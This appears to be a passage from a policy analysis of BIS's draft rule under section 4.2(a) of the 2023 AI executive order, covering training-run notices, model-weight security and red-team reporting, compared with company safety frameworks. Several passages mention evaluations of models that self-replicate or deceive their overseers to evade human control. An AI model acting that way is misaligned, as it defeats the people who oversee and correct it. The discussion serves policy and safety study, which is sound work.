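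| 15 July | Second notice | Report the current run and plans to 15 January |
| 22 July | BIS sends questions | Answer by 21 August |
| 6 August | Training ends | None |
| 10 September | The company releases the model | None |
| 15 October | Third notice | Report the run as a past activity, and plans to 15 April |
| 22 October | BIS sends questions | Answer by 21 November |
| 15 January | Fourth notice date | Affirm that there is nothing to report |

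If the company trains nothing else of this size, it sends its seventh affirmation on 15 July of the third year, almost two years after the run ended.

The entry for 15 October depends on which part of BIS's notice governs. In the explanatory part, BIS wrote that companies would report activities that occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones. The draft regulation would require companies to identify planned activities but does not clearly cover a run that has already finished. A company that followed only the regulation could affirm on 15 October that it had nothing to report. BIS would then have no notification to follow up with questions, and the company's previous affirmation would have been three months earlier.

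Under the quarterly schedule, BIS could also have learned of some runs only after they had finished. A developer with a cluster three times as fast could finish the same run in about 22 days. If it decided on the run on 16 April and started immediately, it would finish by mid-May, two months before the next notice was due.

### No link to release

The legal texts did not require companies to report test results before releasing a model, though readers could easily conclude otherwise from Buchanan's remark about safety before release, which Boak reported in January 2024. Section 4.2(a) required information "on an ongoing basis", and BIS tied the dates in the draft rule to the calendar and to its own questions. In the worked year, the company releases its model on 10 September. If it finishes its last red-team tests after answering BIS on 21 August, the draft rule lets it report the results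 as late as 21 November, 72 days after the release.

Results could also have arrived well before a release if the company tested early and released late. Unlike a duty based on release, a duty based on training would have covered models that a company used internally and never released. MIRI thought internal use mattered enough that BIS should ask how developers were using their models to speed up their own AI research.

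The same October 2024 fact sheet reported that the government's US AI Safety Institute had begun testing major new models before deployment, but under agreements with two leading companies.

### What reporting would have cost

BIS estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, which works out to about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The 333 hours is the minimum per company, since the same total spread over five companies comes to 1,000 hours each, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, described it as the maximum.

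The Chamber, SIIA and CCIA all told BIS that the estimate was too low, and CCIA said it "vastly underestimates" the work. None of them offered its own figure. The Chamber said a report would need staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support them. If five teams shared 83 hours, each would have about two working days a quarter, which looks short for describing a security program or a set of biological tests.

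Even a large error in BIS's estimate would have been small compared with the cost of training. At ten times the estimate, or 3,330 hours, and an assumed $200 an hour, a company would spend about $670,000 a year, roughly 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computation in a single run at the threshold. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favors regulation, likewise called compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models (*Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements*, 2024). SIIA also worried about start-ups, but a start-up that can pay for such a run is not short of money in the usual sense. Specialists' time is more likely to be scarce, since the people who test the models would also have to write much of the report.

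### The dispute over frequency

BIS collected the comments on its proposal under docket number BIS-2024-0047. Trade associations wanted less frequent reports. CCIA and SIIA proposed reporting every six or twelve months, and the Chamber would accept only annual reports. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. It argued that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule and would struggle to review so much material so quickly.

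The six-month horizon weakens the case for quarterly notices, since half-yearly notices would also cover the whole year. Any run planned six months ahead would appear in one half-yearly notice before it started, or in two quarterly ones. Annual notices with the same horizon would leave half of each year uncovered, and extending the horizon to twelve months would require companies to predict further ahead than they can. MIRI pointed out that fast progress already made it hard for developers to know their plans six months ahead. It found the quarterly schedule generally appropriate and considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient.

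CCIA's 60-day limit would also have had a drawback. In the worked year, the answers to BIS's April questions would have been due on 21 June, after training had started, whereas the 30-day limit makes them due ten days before it starts. BIS could not have stopped the run in either case, but under the 60-day limit it would have lost the chance to raise a security concern while the company could still easily act on it.

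Several safety organizations thought any fixed schedule would be too slow. MIRI proposed that a company which unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold should notify BIS within about one business week. It warned that companies might otherwise start risky runs just after filing a report. It also wanted the interval between reports to follow the typical length of large training runs, so that BIS would ask more often if runs became shorter. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, asked for notice within a week when a model showed unexpected dangerous abilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended reports outside the schedule for sudden breakthroughs. Half-yearly reports combined with a one-week duty to report unplanned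 runs would have met much of the industry's objection. They would also have caught the run decided on 16 April, which would have gone unreported until July under the quarterly rule.

The trade groups had a stronger point about work already reported. The Chamber asked whether a company must keep reporting the same cluster every quarter, and CCIA suggested a short statement that the cluster was still operating. BIS had more or less agreed in the explanatory part of the notice, where it wrote that companies with no changes could make "a simple notification to that effect". But it left that option out of the draft regulation, where the only short form was for companies with no reportable activities.

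### Sending and storing the reports

BIS proposed that companies send their notices to an email address. Critics and supporters of the rule both objected to this. SIIA described encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, which fails if an attacker gets into the mailbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency runs for software suppliers, and an isolated system for storage. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. Even a short notice that a company will start a very large run in June is useful to its competitors and to foreign intelligence services, so moving only the detailed answers to such a system would not have solved the problem.

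The trade groups SIIA and CCIA also asked for data minimization, meaning that BIS would request only what it needed for national defense. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one, although BIS already treated answers as confidential. MIRI agreed that the material was extremely sensitive but argued that this did not justify weak reporting. It proposed grading the information by sensitivity. New training methods and the location of model weights would get the strictest protection, evaluation results could go to selected agencies, and low-risk material could circulate more widely. Grading would have been more useful than a general limit on collection, because Biden had specifically ordered Commerce to collect some of the most sensitive facts, such as how a company protects its training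 runs.

### How much BIS could ask

The draft regulation listed the subjects on which BIS would send questions. Three of them, training, weights and red-team results, repeat the order's list. BIS added a fourth, which covered any other information about the models' safety and reliability and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Under the draft, questions could also go beyond these subjects. This open-endedness is the strongest support for the industry's complaint about scope. SIIA feared that BIS would collect more data than it could use, and CCIA wanted BIS to develop the questionnaire in an open consultation and consult again before changing it.

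A public consultation on the questions would have addressed most of these objections without narrowing the rule. BIS needed some freedom to ask about new dangers, because a compute threshold does not show which dangers a model poses. SIIA also argued that the questions would have to change as benchmarks and evaluation methods changed. Its objection to questions about pausing is weaker. SIIA thought it more useful to ask whether a company had put the right safeguards in place. But Anthropic had publicly promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and asking a company about such a promise does not oblige it to pause.

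Safety organizations found the list too short. MIRI pointed out that it did not expressly cover computing clusters, although the order required their owners to report location and computing power. It proposed a separate topic for clusters, with questions on chips, electricity use, large customers and hardware sales. It also wanted operators to explain how they would shut down a cluster in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. Chaudhry asked that a company's first notice describe all its activity above the threshold to date and the safety measures in place, because plans mean little to officials who do not know the company's record.

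These proposals would have increased the work considerably, and answering some of MIRI's questions, such as those on novel training methods, would have meant disclosing some of a developer's most valuable secrets. The case for asking them rests on MIRI's view that important advances increasingly happen inside companies rather than in published research. Chaudhry and IAPS also wanted a channel for employees to report directly to BIS, which would have given the agency some check on companies' reports about themselves.

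### Advance notice in the companies' own frameworks

None of the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 promised the government advance notice of a training run. All three companies committed to repeating their tests for dangerous capabilities as the computation used to train their models grew, so each had to track internally much of what BIS wanted to know about its runs. But the frameworks directed that information to the company's own safety staff and leadership. The July 2023 commitments at the White House did not promise the government advance notice either.

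Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it revised its policy and committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard. That notice would depend on what the model could do, which a company generally learns during or after training. In the example year, BIS would have known about the run on 15 April, more than six weeks before there was a model to test.

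## Ownership and security of model weights

The second duty in Section 4.2(a) required developers to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of any dual-use foundation model, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them. BIS repeated this wording in its draft regulation. Officials could not learn these details from knowing only when a company would start training a model. Unlike tampering with the training process, stealing the weights does not change the model, and the developer may not notice because the thief takes a copy.

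BIS wanted to decide which models the government could rely on in defense products. It explained in the Federal Register that it also wanted to check whether the models had adequate safeguards against theft or misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. It therefore wanted information about a company's general cybersecurity resources and practices, and about the measures protecting a particular model.

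### Owning, holding and protecting a model

Suppose a developer trains and owns a model, a cloud provider stores the weights on its servers, and an insurance company pays to run the model there for its own staff.

| | Developer | Cloud provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Holds a copy | Only if it keeps one on its own machines | Yes | Only if its license lets it install the model itself |
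| Protects | Staff access and encryption keys | Buildings, servers and the barriers between customers | Its own accounts and passwords |

Officials who want a defense contractor to use a model need to know who owns it, because the owner decides who may use it. Ownership can change without any files moving, for instance if a foreign investor buys the developer. To know where the weights could be stolen, officials also need a list of everyone who holds a copy, which grows each time the developer licenses another company to install one. Knowing who owns the model and who holds copies doesn't establish how hard a theft would be, because a cloud provider with no right to use a model may guard it better than the developer that owns it.

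Of the three companies, only the developer had to report on the weights, unless the provider or the insurer was also a developer. The provider might have had to report its computing cluster. The developer would have had to describe defenses that another company ran and that it knew mainly from a contract. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic addressed this dependence by promising that its contracts with distribution partners, which offer its models to their own customers, would bind them to "the same or similar safety measures", including similar security.

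Neither the order nor the draft regulation defines ownership or possession. If a cloud provider stores the weights in an encrypted file and only the developer has the key, the provider has the weights but can't use them. A developer could reasonably have reported that the provider did or did not possess the weights, so BIS would have had to ask separately about copies and keys to learn the actual arrangement.

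The draft regulation also tied questions about weights to notices of a large training run or cluster, although weights stay usable for years after a run ends. A developer that trained nothing more of that size could have sold its model, moved it to another provider or had a copy stolen, and still truthfully affirmed each quarter that it had no applicable activities. Even an active developer had no duty to report a theft promptly. If the company in the example year had kept training and discovered a theft on 22 August, the day after it answered BIS's summer questions, its next answers would have been due on 21 November, 91 days later.

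### No minimum level of protection

Under both texts, a company had to describe whatever security measures it had taken. A developer that kept its weights on an office server behind one shared password would have met the duty by reporting this. It would have breached the duty only by hiding the fact or refusing to answer.

The order tied reports on testing to a standard by requiring developers to report results based on NIST's guidance once it existed. Section 4.1 also required NIST to write secure development practices for dual-use foundation models, as a companion to its existing guidance for software makers. But section 4.2 did not require developers to follow those practices or to measure their protection of weights against them.

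Descriptions of security measures would have had some use even without a standard to judge them by. BIS could have compared companies, and it wrote that the answers would help it assess whether the government needed to act to make the defense industry's products more secure. A defense agency could have declined to rely on a model with weak protection. Officials would have questioned a company with poor security, but outsiders such as its customers and investors would not have known, because section 705(d) of the DPA bars BIS from publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

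### What the companies promised at first

Unlike the executive order, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy specified which attackers the company's defenses had to stop. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and required stricter protection at each successive level. At ASL-2, the level of its models in 2023, Anthropic promised to defend weights against opportunistic attackers. It would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment.

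ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain themselves. At this level, non-state attackers had to be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights", and states had to be unable to steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but left out about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. It planned to store sensitive weights centrally and have staff work with them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. It also planned to require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions and to set up decoys to detect intruders.

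Anthropic promised to have these ASL-3 protections in place before it trained a model of that level, and to pause training if tests showed a model getting close before they were ready. If a model had already passed the level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic later described such promises as "if-then" commitments. The policy also treated possessing a powerful model as a risk, separate from the risks of offering it to users. The order's requirement to report who possessed the weights seems to reflect a similar concern.

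OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the beta version of December 2023, rated models from low to critical risk in several areas. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security by the time a model reached high risk, measured before any safeguards, to prevent a thief from bypassing those safeguards by stealing the model. But its explicit limits on release and further development depended on a model's risk rating after safeguards, so late security work would not clearly have stopped a project.

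Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework set out five levels of security, starting from ordinary industry practice, with fewer people able to reach the weights directly at the higher levels. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before suitable security was ready, the company would pause development or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory. Anthropic's promise was the firmest of the three because it committed the company to a particular level of security and to stopping if it did not reach that level.

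### How the promises changed

In October 2024, Anthropic published a more detailed list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only with a hardware security key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, and security staff would plant fake weights as bait. Anthropic called these "non-binding descriptions", but the requirement to reach the ASL-3 standard still applied. The list resembles what a developer might have written in answer to BIS's questions about weights, which suggests that a company can outline its defenses without helping attackers much.

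Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, kept the condition. It allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. That same month, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time to a released model, Claude Opus 4, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

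Version 2.2 also narrowed the security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic announced the revision openly and called it minor. But employees with legitimate access don't need to break in to reach the weights, and the revision came just as the standard was about to take effect.

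Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) made a larger change by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, such as those that could automate the work of large AI research teams, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is intended to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It has set itself ambitious security research projects, but it described the goals in its published roadmap as "not hard commitments".

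Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not matched. Under the 2023 policy, weak protection of the weights obliged the company to stop, but outside these two situations it no longer does. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is somewhat convincing for research and competition but less so for theft, because a company that pauses gives thieves no new model to steal, whatever its rivals do.

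Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. It mentioned no change to weight security in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3, though in version 3.1 it made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has the same main sections as version 3.0.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, requiring high-capability models to have security controls of a defined standard. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision matched dangerous capabilities with recommended security levels, but the company wrote that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By 2026, all three companies had made some of their security promises conditional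 on their competitors' conduct. The order's reporting duty had no such exception, but it only required companies to describe their security measures.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Neither the order nor the draft regulation exempted them. If such a developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to report who possessed the weights and how they were protected, although those questions make little sense once the weights are public.

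A developer that had published its weights would normally still have named itself as their owner, because a company that publishes weights under a license keeps its rights in them. It could have listed its own copies and said only that the public had the rest. Download counts would not have helped much, because people can pass copies on. The developer could also have described how it guarded the files until the release and stated that it had taken no measures since. These answers would have complied with the duty. Only access open to everyone would have prevented a developer from reporting who had the weights, since one that shared them with 50 vetted laboratories could still have named all 50.

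A report on a planned release of model weights would have been most useful to officials if they received it before publication. The order did not require developers to report planned releases, and BIS did not list them in its draft regulation, though it could have asked about them under its general heading of activities that raise national security concerns. If BIS had not asked, a company could have answered the other questions and published its weights the next day without reporting the plan.

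The problem was still hypothetical in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight models of that year, would have needed about 2.6 times as much training computation to reach the threshold. In section 4.6 of the order, Biden had also set open weights aside for separate study, telling the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to him. He noted that publishing weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards.

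The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy, published the report on 30 July 2024. NTIA (2024) presented it as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available, but the detailed advice in NTIA's *Recommendations* is more cautious. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and consider acting if a model crossed them. The possible actions ranged from measures unrelated to weights, such as controls on physical materials, to a complete ban on distributing certain models.

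NTIA's plan relied on closed models as an early warning. If open models match a new ability a year after the leading closed models show it, officials have that year to decide what to do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It argued that restrictions work best before the ability appears in an open model, because afterwards nobody may be able to remove it from circulation. NTIA cited the reports under section 4.2(a) as a source of evidence, quoting the passage on red-team results but not the part on weights. The reports on weights were also relevant. If thieves stole a closed model and posted it online, officials would lose whatever time remained, so they needed to know how well developers guarded their weights to estimate the runway's length.

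Two of NTIA's own observations weaken the plan. It acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from foundation models. It also noted that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, though only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. An open model could therefore match one that officials knew about from the reports and still fall outside the reporting duties.

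Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter than the order on this point. It counted releasing weights as deployment, so before an ASL-3 model's weights could be released, experts would have had to test the model in the form outsiders would receive and find no practical route to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic warned that such tests "may be difficult or impossible" to pass, because anyone with the weights might easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A developer bound by that policy would probably have had to keep the weights private, while the order would have let it publish them and report the release.

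## Red-team results

The last duty that section 4.2(a) placed on developers was to report their red-team results and the steps they had taken to meet their safety objectives. What the report had to contain depended on whether NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming.

Once that guidance existed, companies would report the results of tests based on it. Until then, under the text of the order as the White House issued it, they had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four topics:

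- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread.

Because the duty covered only testing that a developer "has conducted," the order required companies to report test results but not to run tests. Suppose two developers each train a model with more than 10^26 operations. One tests whether its model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and finds that it can. The other runs no biological tests. The first has to report its result, while the second can truthfully answer that it has none, even if its model is just as dangerous. Officials could have learned something from the missing results, and BIS could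 have asked why the company had not tested, but it could not have ordered a test.

The duty to report red-team results may have given companies a reason not to look for problems, but it can't have been a large one, because BIS kept the answers confidential and the order set no penalty for a bad result.

The wording for the later stage is a little stronger because it leaves out "has conducted" and covers a model's performance in testing based on NIST's guidance. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company with no such results would have breached the duty. But companies only had to provide "information, reports, or records", which most naturally means records they already have, and NIST called its guidance voluntary.

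BIS changed the wording again in its proposed rule. The explanatory part of the Federal Register notice repeated the four topics and added "tests related to reliability", but the draft regulation mentioned neither the topics nor NIST. It required only the results of "relevant" red-team testing and let BIS decide through its questions what was relevant. That would have allowed BIS to ask about dangers missing from Biden's list, but companies would not have known in advance which tests the government cared about. BIS also wrote that it needed to know about dangerous capabilities that developers "have identified", so its rule would have depended on the companies' own testing, as the order did.

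The order also leaves open whether a company "has conducted" a test that outsiders carried out. A test that the company commissioned and paid for probably counts. It is less clear whether a test counts if an independent group used its own methods and reported its own conclusions.

### How far NIST had got

Biden gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024. That day, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* announced three finished documents, on the risks of generative AI, secure software development and international standards. NIST released only a first draft of the document closest to red-teaming, a guide to managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) reported that the White House emphasized that the releases had met the deadline. The releases did meet it, but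 NIST wrote on its page about the red-teaming task that it "is developing guidelines".

More than 70 experts commented on the draft. NIST released a second version on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Trump revoked the order on 20 January, before NIST had finished the guidance, so the four interim topics applied for as long as the order was in force.

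The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives a good idea of what companies would have reported. It cites section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order, the provision on red-teaming guidance, as part of its mandate. It distinguishes two kinds of testing that people often call red-teaming. In a capability evaluation, testers measure how well the model performs tasks relevant to a harm, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. In red-teaming proper, a team tries to get past the safeguards that stop users from obtaining that help. The order's definition seems wide enough for both, since it covers efforts to find "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system". However, a company that used the narrower meaning could have left its capability scores out of its report.

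NIST advised developers to start capability evaluations with cheap automated tests and move to more precise ones if the results were worrying or unclear. It said testers should improve the prompts and fine-tune the model to get its best performance, and check that the test questions were not in its training data. For attacks on safeguards, it said the red team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. NIST also wanted developers to compare the team's expertise, money and time with an attacker's, and to make the team's task easier if the team had fewer resources.

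The order's interim wording required only "the results" of red-team testing. NIST asked developers to record, for each exercise, the goal they set the team, who was on it, what access and how much time it had, and how far it succeeded. If a company reported that ten biologists had failed to get a usable protocol out of its model, officials could not judge that result without knowing whether the biologists had two days or two months, and whether the model still had its trained refusals.

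The draft covers only deliberate misuse and expressly leaves out accidental harm. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. A model that copies itself to another server without anyone asking it to is not a case of misuse. The four interim topics applied only until NIST had developed its guidance, so finishing this document could have removed self-replication from the reports unless NIST covered it elsewhere.

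### Gaps between the topics and the definition

The interim topics fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the interim list includes only biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. A model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent would have met the definition, yet the interim list would not have required a developer that had tested for this to report the results. Commerce could have asked for them anyway, since the list set what a report "shall include" and did not rule out further questions.

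The four topics also leave out another of the definition's examples, evading human control by deception. If a developer's tests had shown that its model hid its actions from its supervisors, the closest topic would have been self-replication, but a model can mislead its supervisors without copying itself. NIST's staff seem to have had another danger in mind, since the agency's page on the task describes this risk as helping "bad actors" act deceptively. If the government read the definition that way, a model's deception of its own developers would have had no clear place in the reports.

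Conversely, the interim list included tool use and self-replication, which the definition does not mention. Two other sections of the order may explain the list's biological focus. In section 4.4, Biden ordered a wider study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers "with a particular focus on biological weapons". In section 4.1(b), he told the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to build its own tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, chemical and biological threats, so the drafters may have expected the government to do much of that testing itself.

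### Where the four topics came from

Most of the mismatch disappears if the drafters took the interim list from a different document, most likely the voluntary commitments of July 2023. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to give "significant attention" in their red-teaming to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The order's four topics are the first four of these, in the same sequence. The wording is also similar. The companies undertook to study how systems can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons, and the order uses the phrase "lowering the barrier to entry". Both documents pair the discovery of software flaws with their exploitation.

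The commitments also help clarify the most obscure of the four topics, the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". On its own, this phrase could mean almost anything, from booking a flight to running a propaganda campaign. The matching passage in the commitments concerns "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems", so the drafters probably meant a model that acts through other software and machines rather than one that persuades people. They seem to have adapted the rest of the phrase from the order's statutory definition of AI, which refers to decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".

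Unlike the order, the commitments include a promise to test. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They did not define what would count as a serious result, and they made no such promise for models they never released. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. If BIS had made its rule final, a company could have argued that this condition was met and dropped its promise to test, even though the rule would only have required it to report.

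### What the first frameworks promised to test

The three safety frameworks described the tests in more detail than either government document. They specified how often the company would test and what result would count as a warning. Their approaches differed, and none followed the order's list exactly.

| | July 2023 commitments | The order's interim list | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
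|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological; no level set | Biological only; no level set | Serious if the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks | "High" if anyone with basic training could make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, or an expert a new one | Serious if it gives a non-expert significant help with known biological threats, or an expert with new ones |
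| Software flaws and exploits | Discovery, exploitation, operational use; no level set | Discovery and exploits; no level set | Same general test for misuse; detailed evaluations still to come | "High" if it develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help | Serious if it fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organizations, or lets an amateur carry out severe ones |
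| Acting through tools | Includes control of physical systems; no level set | Influencing real or virtual events; no level set | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
| Self-replication | Models copying themselves; no level set | Replication or propagation; no level set | Serious at 50% success on a set list of tasks | "Critical" if it can survive and replicate with minimal instruction | Serious if it can obtain resources and run copies of itself on rented machines |
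| Other subjects | Bias and other societal risks | None | None | Persuasion; AI research | AI research |
| How often | Each major public release | No tests required | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute | Aim of every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computation counts as a doubling. If methods stayed the same, a developer that scaled up gradually from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to the order's threshold would test twice on OpenAI's schedule, at 4.2 × 10^25 and 8.4 × 10^25, and once on Anthropic's, at 8.4 × 10^25. On Google DeepMind's schedule, the rise in compute alone would not require a test until 1.26 × 10^26,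 although the three-month checks might cover the model sooner. For equally capable models, BIS would have received two sets of results from one company and perhaps none from another.

The companies also disagreed about what to look for. The order asked about the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI deliberately left discovery out of the lowest level of its cybersecurity scale, reasoning that finding a single flaw does little harm until someone builds a working attack and uses it. An OpenAI model that was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them could have had results to report under the order and still have received a low rating from OpenAI.

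Companies and government could also disagree about what to compare a model with. Anthropic measured danger against what people could already find in search engines and textbooks. It excluded rival companies' models from that baseline, since each developer could otherwise excuse its model by pointing to the others. NIST told developers to take existing models into account and measure the extra risk a new one adds. Suppose a rival's chatbot already gives beginners dangerous help with a pathogen, and a new model gives the same help. Under Anthropic's policy the new model's result is serious, but under NIST's draft the extra risk is close to zero. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a report meant to warn the government, because the total danger can grow large even if each new model adds little to the risk from the one before.

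Red-team results also depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI promised to test each model before and after adding safeguards, and to include copies fine-tuned for the particular misuse, to see the worst case. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the dangerous level with further work costing less than 1% of its training. Both practices resemble the order's wording about a model that "could be easily modified", but the reporting duty did not specify which version the results had to describe.

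These levels depended on the quality of the tests behind them. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, found that the company had promised to develop evaluations for replication, weapons and cyber threats but had not yet explained how it would tie the boundaries between levels to effects on society. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Self-replication had the most exact measure, since a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks leaves less to judgment than a "substantial" increase in risk.

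### Did the order shape the frameworks?

The order had little influence on the frameworks' topics. Anthropic's policy, which predates the order, already covered two dangers, misuse and self-replication. In its update for the AI Safety Summit, also published before the signing, OpenAI said it would track risks from cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats, persuasion, and "autonomous replication and adaptation". Its December 2023 framework covers the same four areas but includes replication under the broader category of model autonomy.

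Shared sources explain the overlap better. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the July commitments, which list weapons, hacking and self-replication. Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with inspiring its policy, and OpenAI's framework linked to ARC Evals' account of such policies.

The differences also suggest that the order had little influence on which subjects the companies chose. If OpenAI had rewritten its list to match the order, it would probably have included tool use, which its list lacks, and left out persuasion, which appears in neither the order nor the commitments. Google DeepMind had more time to take account of the order, and its 2024 framework does cover weapons, hacking and replication. But it also has no category for tool use, and it added automated AI research, which Biden's list lacks. The order may still have encouraged the companies to publish, or to describe their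 tests in terms that officials would recognize, but this would probably have affected presentation more than the choice of subjects.

### How the test lists changed

All three companies have since revised what they test for. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the October 2024 version. Under that version, two kinds of ability triggered stronger safeguards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research. Self-replication was no longer a separate trigger. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic puts its findings into regular Risk Reports, with rules on timing, redactions and outside review.

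In April 2025, OpenAI cut the dangers tracked under its framework to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which it left to its rules on product use, and moved nuclear and radiological threats and autonomous replication to a group it would study without the same commitments. In February 2025, Google DeepMind widened its biological category to include chemical, radiological, and nuclear weapons, dropped its autonomy category, and added one for models that might deceive the people overseeing them. That September it added harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped.

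These changes would have affected any reports to the government. By the end of 2025, none of the three frameworks treated self-replication as a separate trigger for stronger safeguards. If the companies had tested for it less as a result, the order's wording would have let them report less about it. All three had also come to treat automated AI research as a serious danger, but Biden's list did not mention it. BIS could have asked about it under the general safety and national security heading in its draft regulation, but the order's interim list would have needed an amendment to cover it.

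### Two system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what it found. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after releasing the model. More than 100 outside red-teamers had tested it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. With ten attempts at each exercise, GPT-4o solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the full series of tasks needed to replicate itself, though it completed some of the steps. OpenAI rated the model in the four categories of its first framework: low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium for persuasion. It gave the medium rating because GPT-4o's writing was more persuasive than human writing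 in three of twelve comparisons.

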